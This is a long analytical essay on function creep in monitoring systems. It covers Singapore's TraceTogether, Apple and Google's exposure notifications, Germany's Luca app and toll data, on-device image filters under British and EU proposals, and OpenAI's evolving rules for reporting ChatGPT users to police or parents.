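| Who told people they were at risk | Contact tracers | Their own phone | The health office |

Singapore released TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to log nearby users, encrypted the log on the phone and deleted entries after 25 days. If the owner tested positive, the log went to the health ministry, which held the key needed to identify the people in it. In June, Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament that the data "is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). A few days later he told a press conference that it was "purely for contact tracing,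 period", according to MustShareNews' *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder*.

The police had already asked for the data by then, for a murder in May. They got nothing useful, because the suspect had not installed the app. The public did not learn that the police could obtain the data until 4 January 2021, when a member of parliament asked about it. Tan (2021) replied for the government, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data for criminal investigations. The app's privacy statement changed at about the same time, and the opposition politician Giam (2021) published the old and new versions in *TraceTogether and police investigations*.

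The next day Balakrishnan explained that the police could order someone to hand over a phone or a TraceTogether token, a small device for people without a suitable phone. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), he admitted, "I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." By then 78% of residents had joined. Three days later the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office acknowledged the government's error in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021).

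Singapore's police could legally obtain TraceTogether data from the first day under the Criminal Procedure Code, a general law that the minister had overlooked when promising otherwise. Most people who joined before January 2021 did so on the basis of that mistaken promise. Police access required no change to the app or the Code, which makes TraceTogether an unusual kind of function creep. Its official purpose was always narrower than the uses the law allowed.

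Police use of the data then stayed more limited than critics might have expected. In February Parliament restricted it to seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism and kidnapping. Several members wanted to include more offences. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would help to solve crimes such as "outrage of modesty", Singapore's term for molestation, but refused to add them. Participation remained high and had passed 80% by the time of the debate, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021), a notice from MDDI, the ministry for digital affairs. In April 2022 the home affairs minister reported that the police had made no further requests (Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal Investigations*). The government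 closed the system in January 2024 and deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder. The police will keep those indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes the companies' system, which worked differently. Each phone broadcast a random number that changed every 10 to 20 minutes, and stored the numbers it received from other phones. A person who tested positive could agree to publish the keys to their own recent numbers. Every phone downloaded the published keys at least once a day, checked them against the numbers it had stored, and warned its owner if it found a match. The health authority could see the published keys and learned the date, length and signal strength of a contact, but not who had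 met whom.

Both systems initially stored records of contacts on the phone, but in Singapore a ministry could translate those records into names, while no office could do so under the Apple and Google design. A police officer who seized one phone would have found a list of numbers broadcast by strangers' phones, without names. An investigator with two phones might in principle have shown that their owners had been close to each other, but could not have obtained a list of everyone either of them had met.

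Singapore had refused the design because this protection limited contact tracing. *Two reasons why Singapore is sticking with TraceTogether’s protocol* (2020), from the government's technology agency, GovTech, gives the example of three infected people who mix with three others. Apple and Google's system would warn the three others but would not tell contact tracers which infected person had exposed them, so the tracers could not reconstruct the chain of infection. The government later credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. According to 9to5Mac, the Apple and Google system failed to gain wide use because states and health agencies adopted it unevenly.

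In April 2021, the health service for England and Wales wanted to update its COVID contact-tracing app, which ran on Apple and Google's system, to encourage infected users to upload a history of the venues they had visited. Apple and Google blocked the update because they forbade apps on the system to collect location data (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing*). Scotland already had an app that shared venue histories, but it did not break the rule because it was separate from the contact-tracing app.

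Mathematics was only part of what kept the system narrow. The design kept out names, but the rule against collecting locations was in a contract, which two companies enforced against an elected government. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group supported the block, but said people should also worry about the companies' power to impose it. A company that can refuse a government's change to a phone system can also make its own changes.

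The Exposure Notifications system kept its limits until it was shut down. American health authorities switched it off on 11 May 2023, and California's public health department (CDPH) says the system never collected or stored names or locations. iPhones deleted the stored contact data automatically. Google withdrew the API for other apps in September 2023, according to its developer notice, *Update layanan Exposure Notifications API*.

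Luca, a privately developed German app, fell between the two designs. Guests entered their personal details and scanned a code on arrival at a restaurant or event. The data stayed encrypted unless the venue and the local health office both agreed to unlock it, and a federal law restricted its use to contact tracing. In November 2021 a man fell to his death after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. The police and prosecutors persuaded the health office to release the guest data, then contacted 21 potential witnesses, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). The police apparently persuaded the office by faking an infection at the restaurant, 9to5Mac (2022) reported. Luca's developer said it often received police requests and routinely refused them.

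Politicians called the access an abuse, and the Mainz prosecutors promised not to use the data further. But the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz told the state parliament in *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 24. März 2022* (2022) that the region's chief prosecutor had reviewed the access and concluded it was lawful. The review also covered paper guest lists. It approved their use in two investigations of attempted manslaughter and one of theft by a gang, because the crimes outweighed the guests' privacy. It did not approve their use against a man who had directed a sexualised insult at a waitress in a sports bar, whom the police had identified from the form he filled in. The law reserved the data for infection control, but within about a year requests for it had extended to a case of insult.

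Germany allows a closer comparison than Singapore does because the same police forces operated alongside both designs. Its official tracing app, Corona-Warn-App, ran on Apple and Google's system, and police directed their requests for names to Luca and paper lists, which recorded them. The comparison is imperfect because Luca replaced guest lists that venues had to keep by law, and those lists needed guests' details to be useful. Still, it supports the narrow-limits view in one respect, since encryption and a statute did not protect Luca's data once an official with the authority to unlock it agreed to do so.

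### German toll data

Since 2005 Germany has charged lorries for using its motorways through a system that records where and when they travel. These records would be very useful for finding a murderer who drives a lorry, but the toll act forbade this use. According to a research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, the act allowed processing of the data only for the act's own purposes and ruled out any transfer, use or seizure under other laws. This prevented the kind of problem that arose in Singapore, where a general police power applied because nobody had excluded it.

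Politicians have tried to remove the limit. In 2005 the interior minister announced a bill to lift it, and Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* objected that the Bundestag had approved the toll system only on this condition. When justice ministers later discussed using the data in prosecutions, opponents called it a breach of promise, an accusation that appears in the headline of *Mautdaten*. The act that replaced the original in 2011 nevertheless kept the limit.

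The system has changed in smaller ways. A bill that reached the Bundestag in 2021 sought to clarify the use of toll data for statistics and as evidence against drivers who had not paid. Another, Bundestag (2025), created a legal basis for collecting data through an app on the driver's own device. Collecting unpaid tolls is part of the original purpose. Statistics are a further use, though a mild one, and the government proposed it openly to parliament. The toll case is the best evidence that a legal limit can survive even when the data would be useful for other purposes, although the limit needs defending each time a serious crime makes the data attractive.

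### How much the cases prove

Most of these systems widened, but they are weak evidence of how often monitoring systems widen in general. People write case studies about monitors that do something unexpected, so they leave out cameras that have caught only shoplifters for 20 years.

Published cases can misrepresent how often monitoring systems widen. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 1,000 systems widen, and that journalists and scholars write about 40 of those and 10 of the systems that stayed narrow. Among the published cases, 80% widened, but the real rate is 5%. Now suppose that 500 systems widen, most of them unnoticed, and that 40 of those and 10 narrow ones are written about. The published rate is still 80%, but the real rate is 50%.

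Some widening seems to go unnoticed. The public learned about the TraceTogether request months after the police made it, and only because politicians asked. Researchers could count immigration searches on Flock's network because the software logs a reason for each search. In Berlin, a member of the state parliament asked how often the police had sought data from Luca or from health offices, and for which crimes. The Senatsverwaltung für Inneres, Digitalisierung und Sport replied in *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022) that the authorities keep no such statistics.

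Nobody has a full count of monitoring systems, or of those that kept to their purpose. The nearest attempt is a "surveillance barometer" by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg. Two of them, Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling, describe it in *Privatsphäre*, a collection edited by Straub (2023). They say nobody can estimate even roughly how much surveillance in Germany has grown since 2001, because legal scholars have studied which powers the authorities have and largely ignored how often they use them.

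The barometer combines how intrusive each surveillance power is with how often the authorities use it. Its designers score intrusiveness on a provisional ten-point scale, using criteria such as the kind of data, how long the measure lasts and who may receive the results. In early tests, police requests for phone records received a different score in almost every German state because the safeguards differed. A regular barometer could show whether state surveillance as a whole is growing. It would not settle the dispute about function creep, because it does not measure whether each system still serves its first purpose. It also leaves out companies' own monitoring.

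Poscher and Kilchling also describe an expansion that legislators approved openly. Checks against money laundering began as a narrow tool against drug crime, mostly organised. After the attacks of September 2001, governments extended them to the financing of terrorism, and the European Union has broadened the rules repeatedly since. German banks must now keep records of every cashless payment for five years. The expansion is vast, but much of it is not function creep if the term covers only expansion that happens without a new decision.

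The other cases vary in the same respect.

| Case | What widened | Who first made the change | Open decision by a legislature or court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RIPA | Threshold for acting | Individual councils | Parliament included councils in 2000 and restricted them in 2012 |
| Terrorist-content hashes | Harm sought | Four companies | None |
| Newzbin2 | Harm sought | The High Court | Before the new use |
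| Licence-plate readers | Harm sought and recipient | Individual police officers | In some states, afterwards |
| TraceTogether | Recipient and use | The police | Nine months after the request |
| Luca | Recipient and use | Police and prosecutors | None |

The Newzbin2 order is the only clear case in which a public body decided on the new use before it began. In most of the others, people with access to a system applied it to a problem in front of them, and legislators reacted later or not at all. This is a problem for those who favour following the harm through open decisions, because the decision tended to come after the use. Surveillance did not always keep growing, however. Parliament tightened the rules for councils, Singapore stopped at one request and then dismantled its system, and some American cities took their cameras down.

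The cases also differ greatly in size. One request that produced nothing useful and several thousand immigration searches both count as widening, and a list that gives each one line hides the difference.

The two systems that best resisted widening had limits in place before data collection began, and those limits applied to officials as well as outsiders. The toll act explicitly barred the use of toll data under other laws, and Apple and Google's design gave health authorities no names to pass on. TraceTogether's encryption, automatic deletion and published code protected users against hackers and careless officials, but not against a lawful order, because the government held the key.

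## Image checks on phones, from Apple's 2021 plan to Britain's 2026 proposals

Phone makers have been checking images on their customers' devices since 2021. This record is shorter than those of policing and public health, but it concerns the phones that AI assistants now run on.

### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021 Apple announced two image checks together. The first would compare photos that users uploaded to iCloud Photos with a list of known CSAM, and could lead to a report to NCMEC. The second, Communication Safety, would warn children about nude pictures in Messages, the iPhone's texting app. iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27* suggests that the second check met opposition mainly because Apple had announced it alongside the first.

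Critics objected more to how easily Apple or a government could change the photo check's narrow scope than to the scope itself. They also objected to Apple's decision to run the comparison on the customer's own phone.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, saying it wanted more time to gather views. In December 2022 it dropped the plan and told the magazine Wired that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. It said it would invest in Communication Safety instead.

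Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after a child-safety group, the Heat Initiative, pressed it to look for CSAM in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit. He also warned that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others, and to search encrypted messages. Critics had made this second argument in 2021, when Apple answered by promising to refuse such demands and by pointing to the system's design. Apple never ran the system, so no government tested that promise.

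A related product did face a test, which showed that a company can keep a promise to refuse and still leave its users with less protection. When Apple dropped the photo plan, it also announced an option to encrypt most iCloud data, including photos, so that Apple could not read it. Bergmann (2026) reports in *Großbritannien* that Apple withdrew this option for new British customers in early 2025 rather than build a back door.

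### Nudity warnings on iPhones and Android

Communication Safety reached iPhones in December 2021. A model on the phone blurs any image that resembles a nude photo. The child sees a warning and ways to get help, but can still view the picture. At first the feature worked only in Messages, and only if parents switched it on.

Under Apple's original plan, parents of children under 13 could receive a notification if the child went ahead and viewed or sent a nude picture. Critics said this could expose gay or transgender children to hostile parents, and Apple removed the notifications before the release. The first change to this monitor's scope therefore narrowed it, because parents would no longer be notified.

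The later changes have all gone the other way.

| When | What Apple changed | Part of scope that widened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Added videos and more ways of sharing, such as AirDrop; switched the warnings on by default for children under 13; let adults turn on a similar warning for themselves | Data examined, people covered |
| Autumn 2025 | Switched the warnings on by default for ages 13 to 17; added live FaceTime calls and shared photo albums | People covered, data examined |
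| Spring 2026, in Britain | Switched safety features on by default for anyone it had not verified as over 18 | People covered |
| Autumn 2026 | Added gore and violence in shared images and videos | Harm sought |

Apple announced these changes, but some were easy to miss. Apple (2025) mentioned FaceTime calls and shared albums in the last item of a list headed "Additional Improvements for Families". Apple (2026) covered gore and violence in one sentence of a press release mostly about parental controls.

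That sentence described the first change in the kind of harm the monitor detects. Some children would welcome the change. Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety* (2026) reproduces a Commons debate in which an MP quoted a boy who had seen terrorist beheadings online and wanted politicians to keep such material away from him. But violence is a looser category than nudity, and a model that detects it could also hide news footage of a war or a friend's photo of a broken arm.

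The change may also spread to other companies' apps. Apple lets developers use its image checks through a tool called SensitiveContentAnalysis. In 2025 Apple described the tool as a way to detect and blur nudity, and in 2026 as a way to protect children from content "like violence or nudity". A developer who adopted it to detect nudity may now find it easy to use for violence too.

Google announced similar warnings for Google Messages, its texting app for Android, in October 2024. The app blurs images that may contain nudity, warns users who try to send or forward one, and points them to help. The warnings are on by default for under-18s, and adults can opt in. The checks run on the phone, using a component called SafetyCore that Google installed in the background on many devices. Some users found it months later and complained that nobody had told them. Google says the images stay on the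 phone, so the complaint was more about notice than reporting, but the case shows that a company can install the software needed for monitoring well before a phone's owner knows about it.

Over five years, these warnings have spread to more people, more data and a second kind of harm, but they remain local-only interventions because none of them sends an image or an alert to Apple, Google or the police on its own. In some countries, users can choose to report harmful content directly to Apple, which plans to offer this option worldwide.

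### Britain's demand for blocking on children's devices

In December 2025 the British government pledged, in its strategy on violence against women and girls, to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their phones. The UK Government's *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy* gave the aim as protecting young people from grooming, extortion, bullying, harassment and sexual abuse. Ministers said they would work with technology companies and build on existing smartphone nudity filters. The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the pledge and immediately asked for the measures to become mandatory.

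On 8 June 2026 the government moved from partnership to the three-month demand that Starmer made to Apple and Google. According to the UK Government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, Apple's filter still ignored the camera, search and other companies' messaging apps. The government wanted filters that:

- cover the whole device, including phones and tablets that people already own
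- block nude images instead of blurring them
- are on by default, so that only someone who passes an age check can turn them off

This would examine more data than Apple's warnings did and bring a stronger response. Ministers now also wanted to stop children from seeing pornography, a purpose they had not given in December. The government threatened fines if the companies refused and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives.

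The government demanded that companies introduce the filters "without threatening privacy or collecting any data". As evidence that this was possible, it pointed to HarmBlock, software from the British firm SafeToNet. HarmBlock blocks nude content and stops the camera from taking nude pictures of children. SafeToNet's chairman says no data enters or leaves the application. However, *Scanning the Screen*, a policy analysis from June 2026, notes that HarmBlock works only on Android.

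The age check is harder to reconcile with that condition. A filter can run without sending anything, but an adult who wants to turn it off must prove their age to someone, and that proof is personal data. In practice, the filter would stay on for children and for every adult who has not proved their age.

### Why only nudity?

On the day of the announcement, the minister for AI and online safety, Kanishka Narayan, answered questions in the House of Commons. One MP was concerned that the plan covered only nudity. Her son had seen images of the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk without looking for them, and she asked the minister to include extreme violence and sites that encourage self-harm. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan replied that existing law already required platforms to deal with such material. He added that the plan concerned "a very specific classifier of nudity"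 and that classifiers for violence were much harder to build.

Apple announced its own filter for gore and violence the same day. Narayan may still be right that such a filter makes more mistakes, but his technical reason for stopping at nudity now looks much weaker. He also offered to work with MPs on "what more we can do". The exchange is a small example of the pressure Abelson and colleagues predicted. That pressure came from a parent with a reasonable request, before the government had committed to a law.

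Most MPs who spoke supported the plan. Its clearest opponent was Suella Braverman of Reform UK, a right-wing party, who feared it could lead to state surveillance and digital identity checks for everyone. She preferred parental controls.

### How companies, charities and privacy groups replied

Child-protection groups welcomed the demand. The NSPCC, a children's charity, said children would face devastating harm every day that the protections were missing. The National Crime Agency (2026) said that preventing children from taking, sharing or receiving nude images could stop abuse before it starts. This was one of six changes it wanted, and it also asked companies to remove features that let offenders message children on end-to-end encrypted apps. Barnardo's, another charity, asked for "strong reporting and safeguarding mechanisms" and said children who share images needed support instead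 of shame. It did not say that phones should report automatically, but a filter that only blocks an image does not alert anyone that a child needs help.

Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, responded with a statement called "Surveillance Is Not Safety". Signal objected that people would have to prove their age, have their content scanned, or both, just to communicate, and that the plan would strengthen the dominance of Apple, Google and Microsoft. The Open Rights Group predicted that the scanning infrastructure "will be expanded".

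*Scanning the Screen* finds Signal's position too absolute because Signal hardly acknowledges that devices play a part in the abuse. It finds the case for on-device protection strong, but criticises the government for proposing no safeguards against a future government widening the scanning. This criticism is more useful than the general charge of surveillance because Parliament could address it in legislation.

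Apple and Google were more guarded. They mostly pointed to their safety commitments and existing measures, then spent the summer in talks with officials.

### The promise of a law

On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the talks had produced "significant commitments" from Apple and Google, including progress on blocking nude images on children's devices instead of blurring them. She said this was a step in the right direction but did not match the scale of the crisis. Stanciuc reports that neither company yet had a device-wide block on taking or sending nude images.

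Nandy committed the government to an act of Parliament requiring protection on devices. She also said the government would require apps that children use to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity, and would explore what legislation this needed. The plan now covered app makers as well as operating system makers.

The harm behind the plan is serious, but ministers have not always described it consistently. Nandy told MPs that children had generated 91% of "these images" themselves, and Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record, marks a correction to the passage. The next day the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said that 91% of online child sexual abuse reports in 2024 contained content that children had made. The two claims differ because one report can cover many images. The department also said that Report Remove, a service that helps children get sexual images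 of themselves taken down, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Some of that rise could reflect wider awareness of the service.

The department based the planned law on three principles:

- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images on any part of a device, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filters should be on by default, so that parents do not have to act.
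- The only way to take, view or send nude images should be for an adult to pass a robust age check.

The principles do not say how an age check should work, who should run it, what happens to the proof of age afterwards, or whether a blocked image could lead to a report. A bill would have to settle these details. Neither the principles nor Nandy's opening statement repeats the June condition against collecting data. The condition may still stand, but it is not legally binding until Parliament puts it into law.

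Nandy also said the government will reconsider whether it needs a law if the companies build the protections themselves. In October a group of parliamentarians urged Apple and Google to quickly introduce nudity blocking on children's phones, according to the NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026).

### The campaign to cover every phone

In November a cross-party group of MPs and peers went much further, calling for every phone and tablet to detect and block CSAM, whatever the age of its owner, according to the Observer. The group is led by Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP who resigned as safeguarding minister in May, partly over the government's hesitation about protection on devices.

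Under the proposal, as Bergmann describes it, the operating system would automatically check images and videos and obscure suspicious ones before they appeared on the screen. The filter would also cover AI-generated material, stop people from creating abuse images and block livestreams of abuse. A compulsory update would add the filter to devices already in use. Campaigners cite figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, which confirmed more than 312,000 reports of abuse material in 2025, 7% more than the year before. The number of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 to about 3,440.

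The campaign's proposal is narrower than the September plan because it targets abuse images, not ordinary nudity. But it would cover far more people. In June the government had said its filters would not affect devices owned and used by adults who verified their age. Under the campaign's proposal, an age check would exempt nobody, because the phone would have to examine every adult's images to find the illegal ones.

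This is also technically harder than checking photos against a list, because new images and livestreams require a classifier. Unlike a nudity classifier, it would have to judge whether a person is a child as well as whether they are naked. Bergmann notes that the campaign does not specify how accurate the filter would have to be or what should happen after a false alarm. An adult whose phone wrongly hides a lawful picture might have no one to appeal to, particularly if nothing leaves the device.

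Pressure to report users would probably be stronger with a CSAM filter than with children's nudity filters, because an adult who tries to open CSAM may be committing a crime, while a teenager with a nude picture may need help more than punishment. Bergmann describes a filter that hides images, and mentions no report to the police. If it worked, phones would regularly detect likely offenders and do nothing beyond hiding the images. People who blamed OpenAI for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker could make the same complaint about a phone maker.

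If the government does not adopt the proposal, Nash intends to put it forward as an amendment to a planned national security bill. Similar amendments of his have failed in the House of Lords. But a Conservative spokesman told the Commons in June that the government had opposed another of Nash's amendments three times before conceding.

On 1 December, less than three months after Nandy promised a law about children's devices, it emerged that the government was considering requiring all smartphones to block child sexual abuse images. The proposal's supporters reportedly included about 50 Labour MPs (Lynch, 2026, *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*).

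### The European Union's proposals

The European Union has been debating a different kind of scanning, one that leads to reports. A 2021 EU law temporarily exempted messaging and email companies from privacy rules so that they could voluntarily look for CSAM and grooming. The exemption was due to end in August 2024, but legislators extended it to 3 April 2026.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would go further by letting authorities order a service to look for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. The findings would go to a new EU centre, which could pass them to the police. Since the proposal did not exempt encrypted services, critics expected it to lead to client-side scanning.

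The European Parliament's position in November 2023 protected end-to-end encrypted messages and limited detection orders to people or groups under suspicion. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a position that dropped compulsory detection but would make permanent the exemption that allows voluntary detection.

Legislators openly voted to extend the exemption, so the extension was not function creep in itself. But the second vote was a different choice from the first, because police forces and charities were by then receiving reports from the scanning and would have lost them if the exemption had ended.

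### Creep, open extension, or both

Most of these extensions have been made or proposed openly. British ministers announced each step and answered questions about it in Parliament, and they have promised legislation for the largest change. The campaign to include adults is also public, and Parliament could reject it. Someone who thinks monitoring should extend to wherever harm occurs can reasonably see this as the proper process.

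The decisions were less thorough than that suggests. Before the June demand, the government had consulted the public on children's lives online and received 116,211 responses. The consultation asked about limiting children's access to services that carry nude images, which is a different proposal from a device-wide filter. Ministers had not published the answers to those questions when they made the demand. If Apple and Google now comply voluntarily, Parliament may never vote on the filters. According to *Scanning the Screen*, a voluntary arrangement avoids a legal precedent for compulsory scanning, but an act could set limits and provide oversight.

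Nash's plan to use a national security bill raises a similar difficulty, because checking every adult's pictures is a large enough change to deserve its own bill. Parliament would have to divide its time between his amendment and other security powers. Peers could still debate the amendment and vote against it, as they have before.

Apple's extension of its filter to violent content comes closer to function creep, because the company had justified the original feature as protection from nude pictures. Apple announced the change in one sentence of a press release, whereas the first version had gone through months of public argument. The creep is mild because the filter still doesn't report what it detects to anyone.

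The best evidence for the widening view is how the British demand arose. Ministers asked for compulsory filters partly because voluntary ones existed. They said Apple had "shown the art of the possible" and told companies to activate features they had already built. The High Court had reasoned similarly when it ordered BT to use Cleanfeed against piracy. Within five years of Apple building its warnings for parents, ministers were citing them in support of a law covering every child's phone.

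Some evidence also supports the view that image checks can stay within narrow limits. Apple abandoned the one plan that would have reported people, and it removed the alerts to parents before anyone received one. A law could make this limit firmer by banning the filters from sending anything off the device, but the British government's three principles include no such rule.

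## How AI companies decide when to report users to the police, and how the rule has changed

Monitoring of AI chatbots can lead to an arrest, unlike Apple's nudity warnings, which send no reports. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic run ChatGPT and Claude on their servers, where software can check conversations and employees can read them. The law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, but they have mostly set their own thresholds for reporting threats of violence to the police. OpenAI has publicly described its threshold several times since August 2025, so outsiders can follow how it changed.

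### OpenAI's rule in 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) said that the company's systems sent a conversation to a small team of reviewers when they detected a user planning to harm other people. The reviewers could ban the account, and if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might tell the police.

OpenAI excluded suicide and self-harm from the rule, saying it was "currently not referring self-harm cases" to the police because conversations with ChatGPT were uniquely private. It was considering gentler options, such as letting users choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in a severe crisis.

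This exclusion lasted three weeks for teenagers. On 16 September, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it failed and harm was imminent. Altman also argued that conversations with an AI deserve protection like that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, except for the gravest risks, which reviewers might need to see. These included threats to life, plans to harm others, and "societal-scale harm", such as a massive cybersecurity incident. The August statement had not mentioned this last category.

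Altman openly put safety ahead of privacy for teenagers, and many parents would agree. But OpenAI has to work out who is a teenager. It was building a system to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT, and planned to treat doubtful cases as minors. If the system mistook an adult for a teenager, Altman's wording would therefore allow OpenAI to report that person to the police for suicidal thoughts it would not otherwise have reported.

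Parental controls followed at the end of September. Parents could link their account to their child's but could not read the conversations. Reviewers would decide whether a worrying message justified an alert, and MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts were expected to take hours. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) said in October that the company would share only what parents or emergency responders needed to protect the teenager.

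### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A decision OpenAI made before publishing its August statement later discredited its rule. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Reviewers banned the account but did not report the user to the police, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting. Two days later, on 26 February, the company's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence to explain the decision and what had changed. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found the account only after the attacker's name became public.

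According to the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting users "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even though violence could be imminent. For example, one man might tell ChatGPT that he will shoot his former manager on Friday with his brother's rifle, which gives a target, a means and a time. Another might write for weeks about hating his colleagues, ask how earlier attackers prepared, and say it will all be over soon. Under the old rule, reviewers would probably have banned the second man without telling the police, but now they can report him.

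Both versions of the rule require the danger to be imminent and credible. But if a user gives no date, a reviewer has to infer imminence from the user's tone and behaviour. O'Leary says mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. This may improve the decisions, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check how the rule is applied, because two careful experts could read the same conversation differently.

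According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria if it found the account today. The letter does not give the number of other banned accounts that OpenAI would also have referred under these criteria, which would be more informative than the result for one account.

The letter also does not describe what the attacker wrote. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, says the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers finding no imminent planning. The attacker might have planned it on the second account, or the reviewers might have misjudged the first. A looser threshold would have helped only if the reviewers had understood the danger and the old rule had stopped them from acting on it.

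At least some of the loosening of the rule seems to have come before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol over that period. O'Leary did not mention any earlier announcement of the change in the letter.

Without passing a law, Canadian ministers also got OpenAI to promise to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, keep adjusting its criteria with the government's help, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. Those thresholds determine which conversations employees read, not which ones they send to the police. If OpenAI lowers them, reviewers will read more private conversations even if the number of referrals stays the same.

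### Wider signals and new recipients in 2026

In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the process in more detail. Automated tools, including classifiers, hash matching and AI models that reason about content, flag possible violations. Reviewers then examine the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", which the policy does not list. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal does not reverse a report already made to the police.

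In its April policy, OpenAI also put more weight on patterns across messages, because a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation or alongside other conversations. OpenAI said ChatGPT had become better at recognising such signs. The change addressed a weakness the company had admitted in August 2025, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. At that time, it was also researching how ChatGPT could respond properly to someone who mentioned suicide in one chat and then started another. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gave further details of this work.

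Judging patterns is probably the only way to find someone like the second man in the invented example, but it also means that an old conversation can count against a user later. A person who vented about a divorce in March might look more alarming in June because of that conversation.

OpenAI slightly changed the wording of its referral rule between August 2025 and April 2026. The earlier wording referred to an imminent threat of "serious physical harm" to others, and the later wording refers to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The later wording is broader if read literally, but the difference may only reflect loose drafting, since the same passage reserves in-depth investigation for potentially serious harm.

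In May OpenAI introduced the option it had been considering for adults in crisis, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can nominate one adult, who must accept the role. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes no transcript, and the user can remove the contact at any time.

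This adds another person who can be told about a conversation, but on much better terms for the user than a police referral. The user chose that person, knows the system exists, and gets a warning before anyone else hears about the conversation.

OpenAI's alerts to parents expanded with less choice for the teenagers monitored. The alerts first covered signs of acute distress. In July, OpenAI started to tell parents when it deactivated a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). In August, it planned to add alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). By October, 13 months after the alerts began, it was also working on alerts for teenagers whose accounts it had paused for repeatedly discussing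 violence, behaviour too mild for a permanent ban.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August, says that its system automatically puts anyone it estimates to be under 18 into the teenage version. An adult put there by mistake can leave by confirming their age through Persona, an age-verification company. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not said how many adults it misclassifies.

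On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits. ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It would be able to end a conversation that showed a fixation on violence, and OpenAI might pause the account after several such conversations. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that teenagers would no longer receive practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggested violence. OpenAI was also working to give everyone it predicts is under 18 the stricter limits that it uses after warning signs. ChatGPT would then treat a teenager writing a school essay about a terrorist attack as cautiously as an adult who had sent alarming messages.

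Two weeks later OpenAI announced new measures against child sexual abuse. When a user tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI has also begun exchanging signals about abuse with other companies through the Lantern programme, so a user's conduct on one service can affect how another company treats them.

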